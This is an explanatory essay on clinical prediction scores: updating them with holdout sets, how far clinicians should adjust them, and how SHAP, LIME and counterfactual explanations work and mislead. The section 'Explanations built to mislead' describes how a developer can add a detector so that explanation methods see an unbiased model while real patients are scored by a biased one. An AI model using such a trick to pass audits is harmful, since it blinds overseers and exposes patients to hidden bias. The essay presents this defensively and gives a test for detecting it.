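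One proposed remedy is a holdout set, a group of patients whose scores the hospital does not show to clinicians. Developers train the next version only on these patients, because the score has not influenced their outcomes. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) points out that the hospital has to create this group deliberately rather than pick out patients who had a score but no treatment, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated. The group should be just large enough for an accurate update, since its members lose any benefit from the score. For the invented hospital, estimating the intercept alone to within about 0.2 would take some 2,000 patients, of whom about 120 would develop sepsis without an alert. The paper concedes that this looks ethically doubtful, but argues that a holdout confines the harm of inaccurate predictions to a few patients,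 while updating without one exposes everybody to inaccurate predictions.

Balcarcel and colleagues discuss two ways to avoid withholding the score from individual patients. A hospital group could randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use the score or not and compare patients' health, though such trials are expensive and the score may be out of date by the time they end. Developers could also build a model that estimates each patient's risk under a stated treatment, such as no antibiotics in the next six hours. Ideally, they would use data from randomised trials. Ordinary records are enough only if they include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice of treatment and the outcome.

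A simpler precaution is to record how often clinicians act on the alerts. If they treat nearly all flagged patients, and those patients do better than predicted, the hospital has reason to suspect that the score is working and to leave its baseline unchanged. Few hospitals seem ready to make that judgement. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that many models in clinical use have no plan for updating.

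## What happens when a clinician adjusts the score for one patient?

A doctor may know something about a patient that makes the outcome more likely than it is for others with the same score. Psychologists were debating whether doctors should adjust the score in such cases decades before hospitals had machine-learning scores, when the formulas had only a few terms.

### The broken leg and the record of formulas

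The standard example in favour of adjusting comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who wrote about clinical and statistical prediction in the 1950s. An equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the equation, because broken legs are too rare among cinema-goers to be included in it and this one obviously makes him unlikely to go.

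Gordon Allport, another psychologist, objected to reasoning from groups to individuals. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, we can't conclude that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own circumstances may make it nearly certain or nearly impossible. That is true, but it helps only someone who knows those circumstances and their effects. A doctor who doesn't know her patient's relevant circumstances, and must choose between a drug that cures 80% of similar patients and one that cures 20%, will choose the first even though she is treating only one person.

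The evidence against adjusting comes from a long record of studies comparing experts with formulas. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 such studies by William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The experts did clearly better in only eight studies, and the rest were split almost evenly between wins for the formula and near ties. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the person. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental-health practitioners also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate, with a 13% advantage across the 48 comparisons in its most stringent group of studies.

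These totals are hard to apply to a hospital ward. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* points out that many of the reviews pool medicine with finance, psychology and education. It also cites newer work in which simple rules of thumb sometimes beat statistical models. Most of the studies set the expert against the formula, whereas a doctor with a risk score starts from the score and decides whether to depart from it. The evidence is a reason to do so rarely, since people who are sure they have found an exception are often wrong, but it doesn't establish when she should.

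The two positions are compatible if the clinician changes the score only for information it lacks, and only by as much as that information changes the risk among patients whose inputs to the score are the same. A decisive fact, such as the broken leg, needs no measured weight, but most bedside facts are much weaker. A patient who looks frail, or whose daughter is worried, is probably at higher risk, but nobody can judge by eye how much higher, and the score usually includes part of that risk already.

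### The same fact counted twice

The invented sepsis score puts patient B's risk at 35% because of his raised lactate, age over 70 and fast pulse. He also takes drugs that suppress his immune system, which the score leaves out. Suppose the hospital fits a regression to its past records with immunosuppression as the only feature, and the weight is 1.1. When the score's features are added to the regression, the weight on immunosuppression falls to 0.5.

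The difference arises because immunosuppressed patients tend to be sicker in ways that the score can see. Suppose a raised lactate is 30 percentage points commoner among them than among other patients, and an age over 70 and a fast pulse are each 20 points commoner. The score then already gives them, on average, this much more than the others:

0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6

Immunosuppression adds 0.5 to the score. The 1.1 also counts lactate, age and pulse a second time, which accounts for roughly the 0.6 difference. In a log-odds model the sum is only approximate.

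| Added for immunosuppression | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.6 | 35% |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 1.1 | +0.5 | 62% |

If the hospital sends patients to intensive care at a predicted risk of 50%, the double counting alone would send this one there. The mistake is easy to make because a doctor learns something close to the 1.1 from experience. She remembers that immunosuppressed patients did badly, but many of those patients were also old and had a high lactate.

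Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this error "correlation neglect" in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They model a person who may badly combine her private information with an AI system's recommendation, and they work out when the recommendation improves her decisions and when it makes them worse.

Radiologists seem to make the error in practice. *Against human-AI collaboration* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes the abstract of a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz of radiologists who were given AI predictions. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. The first error can keep a radiologist close to her own impression, while the second can make her too sure when she and the AI agree. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors,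 it is usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

### Measuring what the clinician adds

If a fact missing from the score is in the records, a hospital can measure its weight by adding it to the existing score in a regression on local patients, as Kappen and colleagues did with outpatient surgery. Once the hospital knows the weight, it may as well include the fact in the score for everybody. Doctors would then have to adjust only for information that never reaches the record in a usable form.

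*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, by Alur, Raghavan and Shah, gives a way to test whether an expert has information that the algorithms lack. The test takes patients whom the available algorithms cannot tell apart and checks whether the expert's judgement still separates those who have the outcome from those who don't. Suppose 100 patients all have the same features and a risk of 35%, and a doctor who sees them picks out 30 who worry her more than the others. If 15 of those 30 develop sepsis, and 20 of the other 70 do, the risks are 50% and 29%, and her worry has a weight of about 0.9 in log-odds. If the risk is 35% in both groups, her worry adds no information, and adjusting the score for it adds only noise. Alur and colleagues use the expert's judgement only for patients where it adds information.

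Few doctors see enough similar patients for a hospital to estimate how much weight each doctor's adjustments should get. The hospital would have to pool its doctors and give all their adjustments the same weight, even though some doctors have better judgment than others.

### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

How a hospital phrases its question also matters. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares two questions for an expert whose answer will feed into an algorithm. The usual question asks for her own forecast. The alternative asks how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information that she has but the algorithm doesn't use. The paper calls the answer to the second question a private information adjustment.

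A doctor who gives her own forecast for the patient above has to weigh his lactate, age and pulse again, and she will weigh them slightly differently on Monday morning than at the end of a night shift. Her forecast then combines that random error with what she knows about his drugs, and the algorithm cannot separate the two. If she gives only an adjustment, she does not need to reweigh the lactate, age and pulse.

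The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this kind of random error makes the adjustment question the more accurate one. The advantage is larger when the expert is less consistent in using the data the algorithm also has, and smaller when she is less consistent in judging her private information. It disappears if she is perfectly consistent. Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. A doctor can still answer 1.1 when the right answer is 0.5, because the question removes the noise in how she reads the chart but still requires her to know how much of her private information the score already reflects.

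Most people don't seem to consider whether they know something the algorithm doesn't when they receive its advice. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, online participants forecast the demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to take a weighted average of their own figure and the algorithm's, using the same weights each time, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

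Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas, the manager expects 140, and she always settles halfway, at 120. If she expects 140 because a festival is coming to town and the algorithm has no data on festivals, 120 is too low. If she based her estimate on the same sales figures the algorithm used, she should probably have stayed at 100. Giving the algorithm a constant weight leads people to follow it too closely when they have information it lacks and not closely enough when they don't. In the experiment, this habit raised the forecasting error by 20% to 61%.

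### Whether seeing the inputs helps

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, without showing how it combined them. The forecasting error fell by 25%, because people could better judge when and how to depart from the algorithm. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using their private information alone to decide on a departure, which cut the error by 34%.

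A list of inputs helps, at least with forecasts of product sales, but I expect it to help less with double counting at the bedside. A doctor who sees lactate on the list won't add points for it. But the score also includes part of the effect of immunosuppression, which is not on the list, so a conscientious doctor might notice that the drugs are missing and add the full 1.1. To prevent this, the screen would have to show her the 0.5, which someone would first have to estimate.

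### Overrides of wrong scores in child welfare

The most detailed field evidence on whether staff override the right cases comes from outside medicine. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, computed from public records, for the risk that the child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the screen marks the investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case.

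For a time, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff saw the wrong score for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

Staff did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports before and after it was introduced, but they changed which reports they chose. Among reports with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of reports that the screen marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. The difference was larger where the score was too low, as in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

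| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of investigated families given services |
|---|---|---|
| recalculated score was higher | almost 60% | more than half |
| all others | about 30% | 15% |

The last column matters most because it comes from the social workers who visited the families, not from the score. It suggests that the hotline staff had found families who needed help but whose risk the faulty score had understated. The staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and outside the top band they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as correctly scored ones.

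These staff were unusually well placed to correct the score. They had heard the call, and they could check the county's records, which showed the family's history correctly even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. We cannot tell from the study what happened to children whose reports staff closed.

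The screen showed only the score, not the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the zeros, but might also have satisfied the staff enough that they stopped opening the original records. This danger differs from double counting, and the product-sales experiments could not have revealed it because their participants had no second set of records to neglect.

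### Overrides in hospitals

It is much easier to tell from hospital records how often clinicians override advice than whether they were right. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024, each about an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of the alerts (37%), with rates of 4% in emergency departments and 52% in family and internal medicine.

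Two other comparisons suggest that the overrides were not careless. Clinicians overrode 30% of the alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown and 39% for those with intermediate breakdown. They also overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with an earlier anti-inflammatory prescription on record, against 4% for the rest. A family doctor may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble could go on taking it. Override counts cannot show whether the doctor was using sound private information or renewing the prescription out of habit. The alerts also came from a gene test, not a risk score, so the doctor had no number to adjust.

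An override may reveal more about the clinician than about the recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of a system that recommends starting a 67-year-old with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that helps the heart and kidneys. One clinician agrees with the evidence but refers the patient to a cardiologist because he doesn't trust himself to manage the drug. Retraining the system on his override would teach it that the recommendation was wrong. The paper proposes using such data to estimate both which recommendation suits the patient and which clinicians can reliably judge it.

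Doctors can also ignore a score altogether, which leaves no adjustments to study. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, a score predicting the loss of a transplanted kidney within 360 days had an AUC of 0.923 among the trial's 76 patients, yet access to it brought no measurable benefit. In a survey afterwards, one doctor reported using it all the time, and the others reported using it 0% to 30% of the time.

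### Adjustments set in advance

Some institutions take the adjustment out of the individual doctor's hands and give every patient with the same missing fact the same correction. The American system for allocating donor livers has done this since 2002. It ranks patients by MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), a statistical score for the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The original formula used three blood tests:

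MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Patients with liver cancer often have fairly normal results on all three tests, and a patient with a value of 1 for each scores only 6. But while these patients wait, their tumours may grow until a transplant can no longer cure them. The formula has no term for tumour growth, so the rules gave such patients exception points, a fixed score in place of the calculated one.

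The first values were too high. In 2002 a patient with a tumour of 2 to 5 cm received 29 points. The share of livers going to patients with cancer rose steeply, and the organ network cut the figure to 24 in 2003 and 22 in 2005. It also stopped giving points for the smallest tumours. But later studies found that patients with cancer exceptions still got livers faster than other patients and were less likely to die or become too ill for a transplant while they waited. Since each liver goes to one person, this put other patients at a disadvantage. In 2015 the network made cancer patients wait six months before their extra points began, which narrowed the gap. Since 2019 it has tied the points to the typical score at which patients near the donor hospital or transplant centre receive a liver.

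The network took years to correct the points, but it could do so because it had given the same number of points to thousands of similar patients and recorded their outcomes. A doctor who slightly raises one patient's sepsis score creates no such record.

American cholesterol guidelines use a looser method. Since 2018 they have listed "risk-enhancing factors" for doctors to consider alongside the calculated ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. These include a family history of early heart disease, chronic kidney disease, inflammatory diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis, and South Asian ancestry. For a patient near the threshold for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, these factors count in favour of treatment. The 2018 guideline did not assign a number to any of them, so each doctor has to decide how much a factor should change the risk.

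The list can also lead doctors to count the same risk factor twice. It includes metabolic syndrome, which doctors diagnose partly from blood pressure, blood sugar and HDL cholesterol, but the calculator already uses blood pressure, diabetes and HDL cholesterol. The calculator used in 2018 did not include kidney disease, but the newer PREVENT equations include kidney function, so a doctor who uses them and then raises the risk for kidney disease counts it twice.

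If the decision is still unclear, the 2018 guideline suggests a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries, and a result of zero can justify holding off on a statin. The scan measures something the calculator doesn't include. But calcium builds up with age, which the calculator does include, so a high reading partly repeats what is already in the calculated risk.

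## What does a SHAP explanation tell a clinician, and where does it mislead?

A boosted-tree model such as Epic's can't be adjusted by redrawing a curve, so developers explain its scores afterwards. They usually use SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which gives each feature a share of one patient's prediction. SHAP is the dominant explanation method in research on anaesthesia risk, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's prediction and a baseline.

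### Dividing a risk between two signs

Suppose a model uses only two signs and predicts these risks of sepsis.

| Signs present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| neither | 5% |
| raised lactate only | 15% |
| low blood pressure only | 10% |
| both | 40% |

A patient with high lactate and low blood pressure has a risk 35 points higher than a patient with neither. Lactate's share of those points depends on the order in which the two signs are added. Adding lactate first raises the risk from 5% to 15%, which is 10 points. Adding it after low blood pressure raises the risk from 10% to 40%, which is 30 points. The Shapley value is the average of the two, 20 points. Low blood pressure adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is 15, and the two shares add up to the full 35.

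With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order:

share of feature i = sum over all groups S of the other features of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in the group S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! = 1). The fraction is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. With two features, each fraction is one half.

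A doctor who sees only the shares of 20 and 15 cannot tell that most of the risk comes from the combination of the two signs. Alone, the signs add 10 and 5 points. The other 20 points appear only when a patient has both, and the formula splits them equally.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to divide a prediction among features so that the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature counts for more. But these conditions don't determine what the model should predict when a feature is "unknown". In the example, an unknown sign counted as absent. SHAP normally uses values from other patients instead, and many disputes about it concern which patients to use.

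### Reading a waterfall plot

For a score that simply adds up its features, the share is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value, provided the features are unrelated. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's patients have a raised lactate, 10% have low blood pressure, 40% are over 70 and 30% have a fast pulse. The invented sepsis score then has an average log-odds of

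−3.0 + 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = −2.24

Patient B, who has every feature except low blood pressure, has log-odds of −0.6. The table accounts for the difference.

| Step | Calculation | Share | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average patient | | | −2.24 | 10% |
| blood pressure not low | 0.9 × (0 − 0.1) | −0.09 | −2.33 | 9% |
| fast pulse | 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) | +0.35 | −1.98 | 12% |
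| age over 70 | 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) | +0.42 | −1.56 | 17% |
| raised lactate | 1.2 × (1 − 0.2) | +0.96 | −0.60 | 35% |

A waterfall plot draws this table as a chart, starting with the average at the bottom. Each row's bar moves the total to the right (red) if the feature raises the prediction, or to the left (blue) if it lowers it. The last bar ends at the patient's own prediction. The patient's value appears beside each feature's name, and the software merges the smallest contributions into one row if there are more than ten. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, the default units for XGBoost classifiers are log-odds, so a doctor would be wrong to read +0.96 as either 96 percentage points or 0.96 of a percentage point.

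The last column can also mislead, because its values depend on the order in which the contributions are added. Lactate seems to add 18 points because it comes last. If it came straight after the average, the same +0.96 would raise the risk from 10% to 22%, or only 12 points. SHAP can also explain the risk itself instead of the log-odds, in which case it averages each contribution over all the orders, as in the two-sign example.

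Lactate has a weight of 1.2, but its share is 0.96 because the average patient's score includes 0.24 for lactate. Low blood pressure has a share even though this patient doesn't have it. One in ten patients does, so his normal reading lowers his score slightly relative to the average patient's.

### How the software handles hundreds of trees

The number of groups of features doubles with each feature added. A model with 30 features has more than a billion groups, so most methods estimate the shares from a sample of them. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents TreeExplainer, a faster method that computes the shares exactly for tree models. A boosted model's output is a sum of trees, so TreeExplainer can compute the shares in each tree and add them up. Within each tree, it tracks all the groups at once as it moves down the branches, instead of listing each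 one.

When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the software can follow both branches and average their predictions, weighting each by the proportion of training patients who took that branch. Suppose the two-sign model is a single tree that splits on lactate first, and 20% of training patients had a raised lactate. For a patient with low blood pressure and unknown lactate, the prediction is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

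Lundberg and colleagues tested TreeExplainer on three medical datasets. For one, with 333 features from people with chronic kidney disease, they estimated that reaching similar precision by sampling would take almost two days of processor time, or more than three years if the effects of pairs of features were included. Repeated runs of TreeExplainer also give the same result, which sampling does not guarantee. Its values are exact in that they have no sampling error, but a feature's exact share of the prediction may still not be what the doctor wants to know.

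### LIME, counterfactuals and similar patients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the patient's data, has the model score them, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that one way of weighting the copies makes these coefficients Shapley values. LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values, so its coefficients may not add up to the prediction.

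A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different result. If the hospital's alert fires at 20%, the explanation for patient B is that a normal lactate would have put him at 14%, with no alert. No other single change would have been enough. Someone who doubts a reading will find this closer to what they want to know than a list of shares. But *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people read too much into such an explanation. For example, a bank tells an applicant with $4,000 in her account that she would have got the loan with $14,000. She will assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. If the model is complicated, both assumptions may be wrong.

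A similar-patient explanation shows past patients whose records resemble the current patient's, along with their outcomes. A doctor might see that 33 of the 100 closest matches developed sepsis. Doctors can read this without understanding log-odds, but the matches depend on how the software measures similarity. Patients with the same readings may also have been treated differently.

### Average compared with whom?

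The same patient's risk score can have quite different SHAP explanations in two departments. Suppose that in intensive care 70% of patients have a raised lactate, 50% have low blood pressure, 50% are over 70 and 60% have a fast pulse.

| Patient B | Share against all hospital patients | Share against intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|
| average log-odds | −2.24 | −1.06 |
| raised lactate | +0.96 | +0.36 |
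| blood pressure not low | −0.09 | −0.45 |
| age over 70 | +0.42 | +0.35 |
| fast pulse | +0.35 | +0.20 |

Both columns add up to −0.6, and both are correct. Lactate matters most in the comparison with all hospital patients, while his normal blood pressure is the largest entry in the comparison with intensive-care patients.

SHAP's comparison with an "average" patient can mislead. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain a heart-disease prediction for one patient whose SHAP values total −0.19, which they describe as about 36% below the average patient. Those figures imply an average risk of about 53%, so the patient's risk looks reassuringly low beside a group in which more than half have heart disease. The researchers warn that the average patient may not be typical of a clinic, and advise against using SHAP to compare patients from different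 subgroups.

One reply is that the baseline should fit the question. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites earlier geoscience work that recommends choosing baselines to suit the explanation's purpose. A doctor asking why a patient stands out on the ward needs that ward's patients as the baseline. This reply is sound as long as the screen shows which baseline was used.

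### Two features that carry the same information

Many variables in hospital records carry nearly the same information. Systolic and mean blood pressure rise and fall together, and laboratories calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter, from creatinine. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP can divide the credit for a prediction arbitrarily between such variables.

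Suppose one version of a score adds 0.9 for low systolic pressure and nothing for low mean pressure, and another does the reverse. If nearly every patient with one has the other, the two versions predict almost equally well. SHAP describes each version correctly, but a doctor would see a different cause for concern in each. Which version training produces can depend on chance. In a boosted model, whichever of the two features the first tree happens to choose accounts for most of the signal they share, leaving little for the other.

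In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models with different random seeds and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In theory, a boosted model gives whichever of two correlated features chance favours 1/(1 − ρ²) times the credit of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 that is about five times, though they found a smaller ratio in practice.

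Caraker and colleagues say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, because the models themselves differ. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting a tie where two features cannot be separated, which cut reversals to below 1%. But the average describes all of those models, and the hospital may be running only one. Their theorem also concerns the ranking for a whole model, not for a single patient. For a bedside display, it may be enough to add the two features' SHAP values and label the total "kidney function" or "blood pressure".

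### Breaking or keeping the correlations

When SHAP fills in an unknown feature, it can draw the value from any patient or only from patients who resemble this one in the features already known. Drawing from any patient ignores correlations between features, so it can produce an impossible patient, such as one with a very high creatinine and a normal eGFR. The model's output for such a patient is unreliable.

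Keeping the correlations between features when calculating SHAP values avoids impossible combinations of patient data, but it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. For example, if a score uses lactate and gives mottled skin a weight of zero, mottled skin can still receive credit when the patients who have it are exactly those with a raised lactate.

| Patient with both signs | Correlations broken | Correlations kept |
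|---|---|---|
| raised lactate (weight 1.2) | +0.96 | +0.48 |
| mottled skin (weight 0) | 0 | +0.48 |

If SHAP keeps the correlations between inputs, knowing that a patient has mottled skin also reveals their lactate level, so the two signs share the credit. This reasonably describes what the signs indicate about the prediction, but deleting mottled skin from the score would not change its output.

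*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Breaking the correlations between features suits questions about how the model responds when an input changes, while keeping them suits questions about which features carry information. A clinician who wants to adjust a score is asking about the model, so breaking them usually serves her better, provided she remembers that this tests the model on some impossible patients. Keeping the correlations doesn't cure the instability either, as Caraker and colleagues prove that rankings can still flip if the features have equal causal effects.

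SHAP software has changed how it handles correlated features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with correlations kept, but often assumed that features were independent to make the sums manageable. TreeExplainer's default in 2019 followed the branches of the tree, while recent releases break correlations by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. SHAP's documentation lists both settings. A hospital that updates the software could therefore get different explanations from the same model.

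### When explanations disagree

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to differences in how methods treat correlated features and how they divide effects that arise only when features are combined. On this view the methods measure different things, so they can conflict without either being faulty. GRANITE searches for groups of patients for whom the explanations agree, so that developers know where the choice of method matters. This helps developers more than doctors, who see one chart and don't know that another method would have produced a different one.

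Different models can also reach the same prediction for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used 20 datasets to compare pairs of models that agreed on a prediction. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. Both explanations may be accurate, because the models work differently. A hospital that replaces one model with an equally accurate one should expect the reasons shown to clinicians to change.

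In interviews with 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians, seven doctors and seven nurses, Rahman and colleagues tested how much disagreement between explanation methods bothers people. The clinicians looked at two real patients whom the model had correctly flagged. For each patient, the prototype listed three main factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method was the vital sign that set off the hospital's alarm, but the other method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

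Muddled explanations did not much trouble the clinicians. Twelve said in some form that an alert should prompt them to review the patient and weigh the alert with everything else they knew, so a muddled explanation would not change their next step. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

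Every alert in the exercise was correct, so this tolerance is much less reassuring than it sounds. A doctor most needs a good explanation when the alert is wrong, and Rahman and colleagues call for research on predictions that conflict with clinicians' reasoning. The team also recruited participants through its own collaborators and used a desktop prototype away from the pressure of a shift.

In the interviews, seven clinicians wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking, and one neonatal doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". This preference is also a problem when a model relies on something foolish, because an accurate explanation will then look wrong.

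The same problem affects a common test of explanations, which compares them with the recorded trigger of each later deterioration. If a model predicted a fall in blood pressure from a rising breathing rate, an explanation that named breathing rate would describe the model correctly but fail the test. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), from the same Australian group, used this test and stressed the methods' limitations. A 2024 version of the work is subtitled "untrustworthy but could be useful".

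### Explanations built to mislead

A developer can also make a biased model's explanations look harmless, as Dylan Slack and colleagues showed for LIME and SHAP in 2020. Both methods test the model on altered patient records, many of them unrealistic. The developer adds a detector that sends such records to an unbiased model, while the biased model scores real patients. The charts for a score that relied on a patient's insurance could then show only lactate and age.

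Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, cite later work on choosing models whose explanations always look harmless, and a result that explanations are hard to audit afterwards. Disguising a model this way takes deliberate effort, and nothing in this work suggests that a hospital vendor has done it. A hospital that can run the model itself can easily check by changing only the insurance entry for real patients and seeing whether the scores change. Explanations from a vendor that doesn't allow this test deserve less trust.

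### What a single share cannot reveal

The SHAP software's documentation includes an example from a model that predicts who earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowered the predicted chance. A plot of many people showed that small gains lowered the prediction more than having no gain did. That person's waterfall plot could not have shown this pattern, because it shows how the prediction compares with the average, not how it would change if a value changed.

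In the childhood sepsis model, the predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F until a doctor flattened the curve. Before that change, a child at 103°F could have had a positive SHAP value for temperature even though a slightly higher temperature would have lowered the score.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for methods such as SHAP whose shares add up to the prediction, a feature can have the same share in two models even though risk rises with the feature near the patient's value in one and falls in the other. Someone who sees only the share can do no better than guess whether risk rises or falls with the feature. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for some models SHAP gives more credit to features that are irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones.

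In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it narrows down how the model could behave on other patients, beyond what the prediction already implies. By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of any size, but informative if the user knows the tree is shallow. Critics of such theorems fairly object that they cover every model anyone could construct, including bizarre ones that no hospital would use, but a doctor can't tell from the chart whether her model is that strange. Boosted models use shallow trees, but this doesn't guarantee that their SHAP values are informative, because hundreds of shallow trees added together can be as intricate as one deep tree.

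The 2026 paper on explanation cards gives the example of a chronic heart disease model that assigns a 43-year-old's age a share of −0.22. A doctor may infer that similar patients have similar shares, which holds only if the model is stable around this patient. She may also see that 53-year-olds have an age share of about zero and infer that this patient's score would rise as he ages, which holds only if the model adds up its features separately. In one of the paper's plots, the shares for age rise while the patient's own predicted risk falls, because changing his age also changes the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

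All these readings are safe for a generalized additive model, because each feature's share is the height of its curve. For other models, the card varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and shows the range of changes in the prediction. The doctor can trust the plot for patients like hers if the range is narrow, but not if it is wide. Günther and colleagues do not expect the card to make every explanation usable, and for a model with strong combined effects it may mostly show that the plot is unreliable.

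### From "the model used lactate" to "lowering lactate lowers risk"

Clinicians can mistake even a perfect explanation of the model for an explanation of the illness. Doctors at Duke complained that Sepsis Watch gave too much weight to orders for blood cultures. If they were right, a SHAP chart would show a large red bar for the order. Cancelling the culture would lower the score but would not help the patient.

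Lactate is a more tempting target for treatment because it is a substance in the body. In a randomised trial published in 1992, Peter Stacpoole and colleagues gave patients with severe lactic acidosis either the drug dichloroacetate or a placebo. The drug lowered lactate but did not improve survival. Lactate is largely a sign of how ill the patient is, so a model can rightly use it to predict death even if lowering it does not improve survival.

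Researchers make this mistake too. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* observes that readers often take important features for causes of disease, and that authors may unknowingly describe them that way. However, *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, warns that a high share for embryo quality is not evidence that changing it would change the outcome.

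Sometimes a SHAP chart shows a pattern so implausible that a clinician can tell something is wrong. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, more severe anxiety and self-harm predicted less severe suicidal thoughts. The paper attributes this to clinicians emphasising some symptoms over others when they write notes in complicated consultations. If the same habit had produced a plausible pattern, the problem would have gone unnoticed.

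*cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that two unrelated factors can appear linked when SHAP holds a third factor fixed. To correct this, it proposes calculating what would happen if someone set the other features to their values instead of just observing them. This requires a causal account of how the features affect one another. Nobody has a complete one for a score with 50 features from hospital records, so the method suits small problems that doctors already understand well.

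### What SHAP offers someone who wants to adjust a score

SHAP shows how much each input contributed to a patient's score, which can be enough to catch a mistake. If patient B's raised lactate came from a mishandled sample, the chart shows that the reading contributes a lot to his 35% risk. In an additive score, subtracting lactate's contribution of 0.96 from the log-odds gives his risk with lactate unknown, 17%. If a new sample is normal, his risk is 14%.

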